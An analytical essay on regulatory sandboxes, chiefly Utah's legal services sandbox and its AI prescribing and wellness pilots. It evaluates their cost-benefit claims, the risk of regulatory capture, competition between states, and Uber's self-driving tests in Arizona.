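The Utah programme sorts firms by how much lawyers are involved. It called these categories levels of "risk", then renamed them levels of "innovation" because that sounded less negative.

- **Low innovation.** Lawyers provide the service, but people who are not lawyers own part of the firm, manage the lawyers or share their fees.
- **Moderate innovation.** Software or a person without a law licence provides the service, and a Utah lawyer oversees its development and quality.
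- **High innovation.** Software or a person without a law licence provides the service with little or no continuing involvement from a lawyer.

By February 2023 the programme had received 105 applications, and then stopped accepting more. In January 2024 it had 51 authorised firms, of which 37 were low innovation and 14 moderate. The court had authorised one high-innovation firm, which withdrew without opening.

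A lawyer was involved even in the roughly 20% of services that the programme counted as delivered by nonlawyers. The sandbox therefore produced some evidence about the effects of changing who may own a law firm, but almost none about services provided without a lawyer. Separate rules govern the two, so a good record on ownership does little to justify relaxing the restrictions on software.

Bad timing explains much of this, since the sandbox opened more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Geography also mattered. Programme leaders told the evaluators that some firms stayed out when they realised they could use their new model only in Utah. According to the working group's draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), the court authorised only three moderate-innovation firms whose services had software components. They worked on contract review, clearing criminal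 records, and personal injury and other claims. The firm that cleared criminal records, Rasa Legal, has since left.

### Two staff and a shrinking record

For most of its existence, the programme had two full-time employees and a volunteer committee that met monthly to vet applicants. No technology experts or advanced data consultants helped with the vetting. The court complained in 2024 that some low-innovation firms, from which it could learn least about software, had used a disproportionate share of the office's resources.

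The court also kept changing the terms. In March 2023 it introduced fees and client surveys, and required firms to reach people the legal market was not serving. In September 2024 it reopened applications, required that those people be in Utah, and excluded for-profit immigration services. In early 2025 it replaced an annual fee based partly on revenue with a flat $5,000. Each change was sensible, but together they altered which firms took part and what they reported, which makes comparisons between early and late results less informative. Firms told the evaluators that the reporting rules were unclear, and one called them the hardest part of participating.

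The public record shrank as well. The office published monthly activity reports for most of the period from October 2020 to January 2024, then stopped. In early 2025 it replaced the old reports on its website with a single table. It has since resumed publishing monthly figures, but with fewer measures and no archive. When a firm leaves, the office replaces its authorisation file with a notice of its departure. That makes it hard to study failed firms, which may be the most informative cases.

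In a 2023 survey, participants judged that they had met 76% of their goals at least as well as expected. But only 35 of the 90 firms and applicants replied, and satisfied firms may have been more likely to answer.

### How the evaluators valued the sandbox

In their evaluation, Cornett and Bednarz estimate that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for every dollar invested in its first three years. They compared the estimated benefits to courts and clients with the costs to the court and its volunteers.

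| August 2020 to July 2023, in millions of dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Running the office | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Time of justices, court staff and volunteers | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| **Total cost** | **1.27** | **1.53** |
| Clients' savings on lawyers' fees | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Clients' savings on missed work, childcare and similar costs | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Court time | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| **Total benefit** | **1.49** | **2.62** |
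| **Benefit per dollar** | **$1.17** | **$1.71** |

The largest benefit, savings on lawyers' fees, depends on an assumption about how much of a lawyer's time each service replaced. The evaluators estimated that clients would otherwise have hired a lawyer for 18% to 20% of the 60,798 services. They assumed that each of these replaced one hour of a lawyer's work, at $250 to $260, and subtracted the average sandbox price of $162. If a typical service replaced only 39 minutes at the lower rate, the saving would disappear. If it replaced two hours, the saving per service would almost quadruple. The evaluators chose one hour as a cautious figure, and it may well be, but they did not measure the time replaced.

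The evidence for the other benefits is weaker. For court time, the evaluators estimated how much time judges and staff normally spend on the kinds of cases sandbox clients might have brought. They say they do not assume the sandbox reduced that time, yet they count all of it as a benefit. Without it, the range falls to between $1.01 and $1.26. For missed work and childcare, they assumed that each affected client saved $46 to $92, which is a small percentage of Utah's median household income rather than an amount clients reported.

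The calculation also leaves out the fees paid by clients who would otherwise have handled the problem themselves. At $162 for each of roughly 49,000 services, those fees come to about $8 million. The analysis therefore counts some of these clients' gains but none of their spending, although the fees are not simply a loss, since the clients presumably thought the help was worth the price. It also omits harm from any bad advice and possible long-term benefits, such as keeping a home or a job.

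The evaluators' range is too narrow, even on their own numbers. They divided the low benefit by the low cost and the high benefit by the high cost. Dividing the low benefit by the high cost gives $0.97, and dividing the high benefit by the low cost gives $2.06. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the benefit the sandbox caused. Even a reliable ratio would not show which rule to change, because it combines the effects of new owners with those of new kinds of provider.

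The analysis gives a better count of clients. By July 2023, about 24,000 people had used the sandbox, using an average of roughly 2.5 services each. At that ratio, there had been about 30,000 clients by January 2024, when nine harm complaints had been recorded. The ratio from late 2021 implies twice as many clients.

### Legal AI took another route

According to *Interim Report on Regulatory Reform Progress* (Stiles and Fredrickson, 2026), a justice proposed a committee in March 2025 to evaluate the sandbox and recommend what should follow it. One of the committee's working groups covers AI and legal technology, and its draft is dated 26 August 2026.

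The draft calls the sandbox "ahead of its time". The group says that AI became minimally capable of complex legal tasks in 2025, and that consumers began using it directly, "without the entities seeking authorization from anyone". The group concluded that the sandbox had provided useful but limited insight into legal technology, and that developments outside the sandbox had provided more.

Regulators can learn from a sandbox only about firms that need its waiver enough to enter. SixFifty, which began in association with a law firm, applied to the sandbox early on but operates entirely outside it. It tells customers that its service is not legal advice, that AI can make mistakes and that no attorney-client privilege exists. A company that gets enough protection from a disclaimer has little reason to accept vetting, fees and monthly reports.

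Utah's medical pilots are less exposed to this problem, because a disclaimer can't replace the valid prescription that a pharmacy needs.

### The proposed exception

The working group wants to add an exception to the UPL rules. A technology-based tool, including AI, could provide legal services if it conspicuously told users three things:

- It is not a lawyer and does not provide the same advice or service as one.
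- Using it creates no attorney-client privilege, so what users tell it is not confidential and could become evidence against them.
- It can make mistakes and is no substitute for advice from a licensed person.

Users would keep their existing legal remedies. The second notice is useful because many people probably assume that what they tell a legal chatbot is confidential. American courts have disagreed about whether litigants must hand over their AI conversations, so the notice may overstate the risk in some cases.

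The group's best argument is that the present rule discourages the wrong people. Prosecutions are rare, and everyone tolerates tax software that applies the law to a customer's own facts, but cautious investors and legal aid groups still worry about breaking the rule. Meanwhile, people with no lawyer already use general chatbots to draft court papers. An exception would encourage the cautious providers and attach a warning to their tools.

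The draft offers no evidence that warnings prevent harm. It acknowledges that AI tools still produce inaccurate legal material with some frequency, and that people who represent themselves may be unable to afford a lawsuit over bad advice. The exception also has no reporting requirement, so the court would lose its means of studying the kind of service it had most wanted to study.

Two other states offer models:

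| | Utah proposal | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Exception in a court rule | Exclusion from the statutory definition of law practice | Regulator's policy of not prosecuting |
| Main condition | Three notices | A clear statement that the product does not replace a lawyer's advice | Disclosures, privacy practices and users' acknowledgement of the service's limits |
| Lawyer involvement | Undecided | Not required | Supervision or quality checks |
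| Time limit | None | None | Three-year pilot |

The Texas statute dates from 1999, although the draft calls it recent. The Texas Legislature passed it after a federal judge barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a legal software package. Texas therefore has more than 25 years of experience with a disclaimer rule. Utah might learn more from studying complaints and court cases there than from another round of applications, although most of that experience predates AI that can answer open-ended questions.

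Colorado's policy resembles a no-action letter for a whole class of providers. It does not cover matters involving incarceration, safety or child custody, and it lapses if a provider misleads or harms its customers. Unlike the Utah proposal, it sets a date for reviewing the results, because it is limited to three years. But Colorado's regulators will have little to review unless they collect data before then.

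When the group prepared to discuss the Utah proposal on 2 September 2026, the draft still had blanks, and the group had not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does. The group recommended that the state bar's enforcement staff review the proposal before it went out for public comment. The justices would make the final decision. The group would not keep the sandbox open just to wait for fully autonomous legal AI. If a company seeks a licence for such a product, the group suggests that the court work with the state's AI office.

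Based on lessons from the sandbox, the Utah Supreme Court's working group advises other states to design their data system before opening one, hire more than two people and bring in technical experts when needed. This advice covers how to run a sandbox but not what the law on legal software should be.

### Trials with a closer link to rules

The FCA recently published examples of good and poor AI practice, drawn partly from its testing schemes. Firms that never took part in those schemes can use the examples to learn what the regulator expects. The examples explain how existing rules apply but don't change the rules, and this may be the most common way that sandboxes influence an industry.

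In Britain, a statute also sets out how a sandbox test can lead to permanent changes in the law. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury modify named laws for firms testing new market infrastructure. The first such scheme, the Digital Securities Sandbox, covers the trading and settlement of digital shares and bonds. The Treasury must report to Parliament on the test and can then make the changes permanent, though the Act does not set a standard the test must meet.

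Utah's nearest equivalent is its 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, restricts the sale of users' data, and gives companies a defence against some claims of unlicensed practice if they file a safety policy with the state. The defence resembles a general version of the relief that Utah's AI office had given ElizaChat, the maker of a wellness app for teenagers.

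The dates make it unlikely that results from ElizaChat's users shaped the law. The office signed that agreement in December 2024, and legislators passed the law about three months later. The office said in January 2026 that ElizaChat's reports had focused on how well its safeguards worked and where they might need adjusting, according to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office had consulted therapists before authorising the app, and those conversations could easily have influenced the legislation. Preparing for a pilot can improve a law in this way without showing what happens when people use the product.

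### What would end an AI pilot

Utah's AI office is better equipped to learn than the legal sandbox was. In August 2026 it had five staff, at least one with machine learning expertise, for three participants, although it has since added three more pilots. It has published its agreements with prescribing companies, a status report and some early results from Doctronic.

Utah's AI sandbox does not use a standard set of measures. Staff told the court's working group that they design reporting case by case and may ask for data on safety, effectiveness and fairness. This suits products as different as a teenage wellness app and a prescription service, but it makes results harder to compare. The state's separate sandbox for general business has a firmer duty to publish. Utah Code's *Annual report* (2026) requires that sandbox's office to send the governor and two legislative committees a written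 report with information about each participant by 1 October each year.

The AI office's staff said they would terminate an agreement if a company violated the safeguards, though some companies would first get time to fix the problem. These rules cover a company's conduct, but a company could follow every safeguard and still have an AI that makes too many mistakes. The office has not published an error rate at which it would stop a pilot. Legion Health's pass marks are the closest thing to such a threshold, but they determine when doctors can review less, not when the test should end.

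It is also unclear what result would lead Utah to change its general law on prescribing. If legislators renew the sandbox statute before it expires in July 2027, they could add criteria for making that decision later for each group of drugs. For blood pressure drugs, for example, the statute could require the office to propose a permanent rule if independent reviewers found that serious errors were no more common than in ordinary prescription renewals, and to restore advance review by doctors if they were more common.

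## Regulatory capture, by entrants and by incumbents

Utah's legislature gave its AI office the job of encouraging the industry it supervises, and the office relies heavily on companies' own data. These conditions create a risk of capture, but the public record does not show that Doctronic or any other firm has captured the office. There is better evidence that lawyers, an established profession, influenced Utah's legal sandbox. They pressed for limits before it shrank from 51 firms to 11, although the Utah Supreme Court had its own good reasons for limiting it.

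### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for anyone who claims that an industry has captured its regulator:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could prove wrong. They call this a "defeasible" model.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

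A rule that benefits firms does not meet this test by itself, since officials may have adopted it by mistake or because it also helped the public. A motive is not enough either. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that his letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, records only one man's prediction. They accept that their strict test will miss some real cases.

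The first requirement is difficult because people disagree about the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from statutes. But if an industry helped to write a statute, a regulator that followed it would look independent. Utah also has two relevant statutes. Its medical licensing law reserves prescribing for clinicians, while its sandbox law lets officials suspend that rule. The best benchmark is probably the sandbox law's conditions, such as safeguards, reporting and limits on scope, because the public gets these in return for the waiver.

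Capture can strengthen rules as well as weaken them. Early scholars worried mostly about established firms using regulation to keep rivals out, and occupational licensing was one of the economist George Stigler's classic examples. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry succeeds in weakening the rules that protect the public. In a sandbox, an entrant could weaken the safeguards, and a profession could use its influence to shut the entrant out.

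Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. The sensible response is then to repair the programme rather than abolish it.

### How an entrant could capture a sandbox

In its *Call for Reviewers* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its statutory mission as facilitating "responsible artificial intelligence innovation". The *Utah Code* similarly refers to safeguards for "safe and successful use", so the office has to police products that it also wants to succeed. Congress faced a similar conflict over nuclear power, and in 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry.

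Utah separates the two roles only partly. The state's licensing division must also sign any agreement that waives its rules, but the division and the AI office are both part of the Department of Commerce. Margaret Busse, who runs the department, praised the AI office for "creating a supportive environment for companies like Doctronic AI", according to TechBuzz News (2026). The division's signature is therefore a weaker check than approval from an agency outside the department would be.

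Officials also negotiate the rules firm by firm. An applicant may propose its own safety benchmarks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, but the office and the agency concerned must approve them, with advice from clinical reviewers. The office then publishes the agreement. This suits products that differ a lot, but the company knows its product best and makes the first offer, while patients and competing firms take no part. Legion Health's agreement had a pass mark, while Doctronic's original agreement did not. The office may have learned from the first agreement, Doctronic may have bargained better, or officials may have wanted stricter terms for psychiatric drugs. Utah could help outsiders judge between these explanations by publishing the earlier drafts.

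Relying on a firm's data is a subtler problem. Doctronic writes the monthly reports, employs the doctors who review its AI, and rated how serious those doctors' disagreements with the AI were. Officials who see a product mainly through the company's reports may come to share the company's view of it, even if nobody pressures them.

The prospect of a job in industry can also influence regulators. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in decisions that favoured industry and left for a regulated company just over a year later. They treat this as grounds for suspicion, not proof. Utah's published documents do not mention a similar move from its AI office. The office is small, so losing even one employee to a company it supervised would matter, and a compulsory waiting period would be an easy precaution.

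Finally, officials have staked their reputations on these pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the Doctronic agreement as the first of its kind in the country. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, called medicine "traditionally a protected domain" that needed a "regulatory reset". He expected the pilot to produce "a robust evidentiary case" for best practices. Boyd could still run a strict test, but officials who have publicly predicted success may find it harder to announce a failure.

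### Allen's critique of sandboxes

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, at first supported sandboxes conditionally. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019), she proposed one for the United States and thought the best argument for it was that regulators would learn how to cope with new financial products.

Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, was more pessimistic. She argued that consumers rarely organise to defend financial protections except after a crisis, while the interests that want to remove those protections are well organised. She also predicted that regulators would keep what they learned to themselves, for fear that other regulators would pass it on to competing firms. But she expected Arizona's sandbox to do little harm, because only six firms had joined by then.

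*Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (Allen, 2025) argues that sandboxes intensify "cognitive capture", in which regulators get most of their information from an industry and absorb its view of the world. A regulator that has selected and coached a firm may become its "cheerleader". The review's most direct evidence comes from Douglas Sarro's research on Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Sarro found that regulators kept supervising platforms under sandbox arrangements long after the firms had nominally left. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already caused harm serious enough to attract public attention.

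Allen's idea of capture is broader than Carpenter and Moss's because it includes regulators who absorb a firm's outlook without the firm planning it. Customers may be as badly off either way, but the remedy is different. Limits on lobbying would do little about an office whose enthusiasm comes from its own statute. The legislature would have to change the office's mission or give the policing to someone else.

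Allen prefers that regulators offer guidance without waiving rules. She cites a 2019 report, prepared for a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion, which concluded that regulators could settle most questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The case for guidance is good in finance, where a firm may mainly need to know how existing rules apply. It is weaker for AI prescribing, because guidance can't make an AI's prescription renewal valid if the law requires a clinician.

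She questioned whether generative AI was useful enough to justify relaxing any rules, and cited a model that could not count the letters in "strawberry". That doubt is much less convincing now because AI has improved enormously. Her argument about capture does not depend on it, and officials may find more capable systems even harder to assess without the company's help.

### Riskwashing and the replies

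Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the FCA's sandbox of "riskwashing". They define this, by analogy with greenwashing, as a regulator making a company's products seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble real efforts to assess and reduce risk. They blame three features of the sandbox:

- A test on a small, selected group of customers can't show how a product would affect the whole financial system.
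- The regulator and the firm settle most matters in private, which lets them shape what everyone else learns about the risks.
- Officials help to develop the product, so they can't evaluate it independently afterwards.

Every early trial has the limits of a small test, but these become a problem if customers or investors treat admission to the sandbox as a finding that a product is safe. Brown and Piroska did not measure whether people do this. They worked from the FCA's public statements and secondary sources, after the sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions.

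Utah's legal sandbox provides more direct evidence. Its rules required some participants to display an official badge. According to committee papers of the Utah Supreme Court (2025), the justices withdrew the badge in September 2024 because of a "growing concern" that firms had misused it, or people had misread it, as the court's endorsement.

Defenders see the close contact between officials and firms as a strength. Allen quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, who argues that both sides learn from it and that a sandbox can respond to new technology much faster than legislation can. Another common complaint is that sandboxes shield new firms from rules that banks must follow. Brian Knight of George Mason University replied in American Banker's *Why bankers should drop their fear of fintech regulatory sandboxes* that participants remain accountable for legal violations and that banks can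 use sandboxes too. This fairly answers the claim that sandboxes are lawless, but accountability still depends on officials noticing violations and being willing to act on them.

Knight and Mitchell are sympathetic to sandboxes, but in *The Sandbox Paradox* they weigh the benefits of innovation against the risk of "regulatory privilege", in which admitted firms gain an advantage over competitors that must still follow the ordinary rules. Some British firms raised extra funding after admission, which suggests that such an advantage could be valuable.

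Brown and Piroska recommend letting more institutions veto regulatory decisions. That would make it harder for one enthusiastic office to favour a firm. But each new veto would give an established profession another chance to block a rival.

### Has Doctronic captured Utah's AI office?

The strongest evidence for capture is a change to data collection. In its status report after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it had adjusted the scope "by mutual agreement" with Doctronic. The office would collect core safety measures first and look at economic and public health outcomes later. It did not list the measures it had postponed.

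The office kept the safety measures, and a company trying to hide a dangerous product would have more to gain from dropping those than from the delay. It still looks bad for a company to help decide what its regulator will measure, and the delay does help Doctronic, which can operate for longer without showing that patients are better off. Other terms also favoured the company, such as the exemption from keeping ordinary medical records and the absence of any cap on patients.

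Much of the later record would make little sense if the office served only Doctronic. The office had a drug taken off the formulary, challenged the company's liability terms, published its own critical memorandum and appointed outside evaluators. The State of Utah's presentation to the medical board also listed third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports, which addresses one of the main ways a firm could mislead its regulator.

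The timing of these corrections is less reassuring, because most came after outside experts and the medical board had publicly criticised the pilot. The Canadian regulators Sarro describes also often waited for public attention before acting. However, the office did remove some riskier drugs before launch, on the advice of doctors and pharmacists.

The third requirement is the furthest from being met. Doctronic applied for a waiver and negotiated its terms, as the law invites companies to do. To show capture, a critic would need evidence such as a message in which the company asked to postpone a measure because it expected poor results. The published record contains no such evidence.

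The office therefore looks sympathetic to companies but not captured by them, since it responds to criticism. The harder test of its independence will come when it decides whether doctors can stop approving renewals in advance. If they can, Doctronic could save a lot of money on doctors' time, and the office would have its best chance to show that autonomous AI works. Utah could make that decision more credible by committing now to publish the outside evaluators' full findings.

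### When a profession regulates its rivals

States usually fill licensing boards with members of the profession because they understand the work, but this also gives those members influence over who may compete with them. The best-known legal case on this problem is *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists. When beauticians and other non-dentists began offering cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board. Few warned of harm to customers, and most were mainly concerned about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and non-dentists left the market. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought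 a case against the board.

The board argued that it was immune from federal antitrust law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, must have the power to veto or change it, and must not be an active competitor in the market. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that states had long staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners, and that the majority had not made clear how many practitioners it would take to control a board.

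The ruling required supervision by someone without a financial stake for immunity. It did not ban professionals from boards or decide whether non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. Utah's medical board has much less power than North Carolina's dental board had, at least over the AI pilots. It could only recommend suspending the Doctronic pilot, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office were free to refuse.

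### How Utah's legal sandbox shrank

Utah's legal sandbox shrank from 39 firms in 2022 to 11 in April 2025, according to LawNext's account of the Stanford study. It had 51 authorised firms in January 2024. The Stanford researchers attributed the contraction partly to pressure from legislators and criticism from plaintiffs' lawyers. Arizona's court also faced criticism but largely kept its approach.

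The Utah Supreme Court's March 2023 letter to the state bar documents the profession's efforts. The bar's governing commission had written to the court in December 2022, asking that participants pay for their own regulation and owe clients the same duties as lawyers. The commission also wanted the sandbox limited to firms that improved access to justice in Utah, and a wider range of people to oversee the programme.

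The court accepted much of this. It required new applicants to show that they would reach underserved consumers, and it imposed duties of loyalty and confidentiality on owners who weren't lawyers. It added seats on the oversight committee for, among others, an elected bar commissioner and two practising lawyers, and planned to move part of the sandbox's office into the bar. But the justices rejected the bar's view that access to justice concerns only people of "limited or meager financial means", and they kept the final vote on every admission.

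These changes gave lawyers more influence over their potential competitors. Running the office cost about $384,000 a year, and the court expected participants' fees to bring in only about $25,000 in the first year, so lawyers' licence fees would cover part of the cost until the programme could pay for itself. The court's original conflict-of-interest rule required committee members to step aside if they or their close family had a financial interest in an applicant or participant, but it had no provision for members whose own firms might lose business to one.

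In September 2024 the court explained its decision to make a much larger cut. Participants would have to offer an innovative service with a substantial effect on underserved Utahns, and existing firms that did not would have to leave. The court said some firms appeared to have used their authorisation to suggest that it endorsed them, or to reach restricted advertising markets. Many seemed to think it allowed lawyers without a Utah licence to serve clients. A "sizeable group" had no meaningful presence in the Utah legal market, and the court's data team struggled to analyse so many different kinds of firms.

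At that point, three-quarters of the firms needed permission only for nonlawyer ownership, and the court expected most of them to leave the sandbox. Not all would have to close, because the court thought some had never needed a waiver and was willing to protect the lawyers at others from discipline if they kept their existing business arrangements. Other Utah lawyers could not use that protection, which might make it hard for a firm relying on it to grow.

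This case comes closer than Doctronic's to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The court had stated the public interest in 2020, when it set out to create an affordable and competitive market for legal services. The bar's actions are on record, and the justices described the 2023 changes as a response to the bar's concerns. It is still uncertain whether the changes moved policy away from the public interest. Removing a firm with no Utah clients did not harm Utahns, but removing one that had been undercutting local law firms could have raised prices.

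Four of the 11 remaining firms offered free services to people on low incomes, who bring lawyers little business. The 11 firms therefore threatened lawyers' incomes less than the departed firms might have. Either capture or an effort to focus on people who had no other help would explain this pattern. Researchers would need to know how many Utahns each departed firm had served, and what those clients paid, to tell which is right.

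The new admission rule favours incumbents in one respect, whatever the court intended. An ordinary law firm can serve only wealthy clients, while a sandbox firm must show that it reaches people the market has neglected. Weak capture is plausible, but the court's complaints about absent and misleading firms are enough to explain much of the contraction.

### Safety or income?

A medical board can have a financial interest in an objection and still be right. Knowing who benefits is a reason to check the argument, not a reason to dismiss it. The record of the Doctronic dispute allows some checks:

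| What to check | What the Utah record shows |
|---|---|
| Do people without medical income at stake raise the same concern? | Yes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also objected to the plan to reduce doctors' involvement. |
| Does the proposed remedy fit the risk? | Partly. Concerns about particular drugs led to targeted checks, but suspending the pilot would also have stopped renewals of much safer drugs. |
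| Do the objectors hold their own profession to the same standard? | Unclear. The Utah Medical Licensing Board wanted a clinician to reassess every refill, while some busy clinics approve them with little review. |
| Could evidence change their minds? | For some, yes. The American College of Physicians opposed autonomous renewals without independent evidence of safety. The board's position leaves less room for this. |

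The financial motive is also weaker than it was for North Carolina's dentists. Teeth whitening was a profitable service, whereas the state describes prescription renewals as administrative work that slows clinics down. American doctors often receive no separate payment for approving a refill between appointments, so AI renewals could spare them some unpaid work. But AI renewals could also cost doctors some income, because an expiring prescription often brings a patient in for a paid visit.

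The board's objection seems to be mainly about safety, although its demand for a clinician at every renewal would also protect clinicians' role. Doctors will have more money at stake if AI takes over more of the work they are paid for, as Nolla's acne service already does on a small scale. The medical risks may rise too, so the state will need doctors' advice more while also having more reason to check their motives. The state could ask the board to name the harm it expects from each new pilot and the evidence that would settle the matter, then leave the decision to officials who neither compete with the company nor are responsible for promoting it.

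## Competition between states

By late 2026 no other state appeared to have followed Utah in letting an AI renew prescriptions, and some had passed more restrictive laws. So there is little sign yet of a race to the bottom in medical AI. States came closer to one with driverless cars. Arizona attracted Uber with lighter rules, one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators partly blamed the state. Arizona's new kinds of law firm raise a different problem, because one state's loose rules can affect people elsewhere even if no other state copies them.

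### What a race needs

One state's loose rules lead to a race to the bottom only under certain conditions. Firms must be able to move there, or at least threaten to. The state must gain something from their arrival, such as jobs, fees or prestige. Its officials must also be able to ignore much of the harm, because it falls on people in other states or because nobody notices it. Other states then lose firms and loosen their own rules to win them back.

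The argument also assumes that the states would be better off if they all stayed strict. But if a strict rule mainly protects established firms from competition, a race to remove it could help the public.

### A two-state example

Suppose two identical states, A and B, compete for an industry worth 6 points a year in jobs and prestige. If their rules are the same, each gets half the firms. If one state has looser rules, all the firms move there. Strict rules prevent all harm, but if all the firms operate under loose rules, they cause 4 points of harm. The firms sell in both states, so each state suffers half the harm wherever the firms are based.

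Each cell gives A's result first and then B's.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A is loose** | 4, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 3 by staying strict and 6 − 2 = 4 by loosening. If B is loose, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 by loosening and −2 by staying strict, because it then has no firms but still suffers half the harm. A does better by loosening, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states loosen and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed strict.

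Now suppose that all the harm falls on the state where the firms are based.

| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is loose** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is strict, loosening now gets A only 6 − 4 = 2, which is less than the 3 it already has, so keeping harm within the state that loosens its rules can prevent a race between two strict states. It may not reverse a race once both states are loose, because a state that tightened alone would lose its firms and go from 1 to 0.

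Officials also respond only to harm that voters notice. If voters notice a quarter of it, a state that loosens its rules alone seems to get 6 − 1 = 5, so states again have reason to loosen, even though residents bear all the harm. In this example, a strict state has good reason to stay strict only if voters notice more than three-quarters of the harm.

The example leaves out any benefit to residents from looser rules. If loose rules in both states also gave each state's residents easier access worth 3 points, each state would get 4 points and both would be right to loosen. Nobody has yet measured the benefits and harms of AI prescribing well enough to know whether states would be right to loosen their rules for it.

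### Laboratories, charters and free riders

The best-known image for the hopeful view of state competition comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent in the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. He wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". He was defending an Oklahoma law that kept new firms out of the ice business unless they could show a need for more ice, which is nearly the opposite of a sandbox. His phrase also applies only if the experiment stays inside the state. A year later, in *Liggett v. Lee*, Brandeis described the competition between states to charter companies as a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

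Legal scholars have long argued about how states compete for company charters. A company can incorporate in Delaware without doing business there, and the state earns a large share of its revenue from companies incorporated there. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had attracted managers by weakening protections for shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every large company.

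Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if Delaware law let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, and managers who needed capital would incorporate somewhere else. On his account, competition should push states towards laws that investors like.

The evidence has not settled this. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996, which supports Winter's view. Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that only smaller companies had this advantage and that it disappeared after 1996.

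Winter's argument is harder to apply to medicine. Professional investors compare companies, and everyone else can see their judgment in the share price. A patient renewing a prescription has no similar signal about how well the AI works, and may not learn about a mistake even after it causes harm.

Other scholars think that states experiment too little. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that a state that tries a new policy takes the political risk of failure, while other states can copy a success without taking that risk. Each state therefore has a reason to wait. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy reviewed this problem in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009) and also expected states to innovate too little in many circumstances, although being first can bring advantages that others can't copy.

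Steven Callander and Bård Harstad identified a less obvious problem in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). In their mathematical model, states choose policies that are too different from each other. A state that tries something its neighbours would never want gives them little to copy, so they have to run their own experiments. Callander and Harstad found that a central government could improve the outcome by letting states experiment first and harmonising their policies afterwards, because each state would then compete to have its own policy chosen.

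These theories seem to predict opposite mistakes, but a sandbox could easily make both. The state that launches the first AI prescriber gets the publicity, while good evidence about the AI is useful everywhere. A state therefore has more reason to launch a pilot than to pay for a careful evaluation of it.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150, and 20 other companies already had one. Permit holders had to report crashes and when a human driver took over from the software. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person still sat behind the wheel. A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, and the company sent its cars by truck to Arizona.

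Arizona required no special permit for testing self-driving cars and no reports on the tests. In 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling state agencies to support the testing. He later welcomed Uber "with open arms and wide open roads" and accused California of slowing innovation.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB also found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

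The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers, and it listed Arizona's "insufficient oversight" of testing as a contributing factor. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and have independent experts review each application, which would include a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers.

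This case closely fits the first part of the race argument. Uber moved within days to avoid a modest rule, and Ducey gained publicity. But the harm occurred in Arizona, where voters could see it. The police released video of the crash within three days, and Ducey suspended Uber's tests within eight days.

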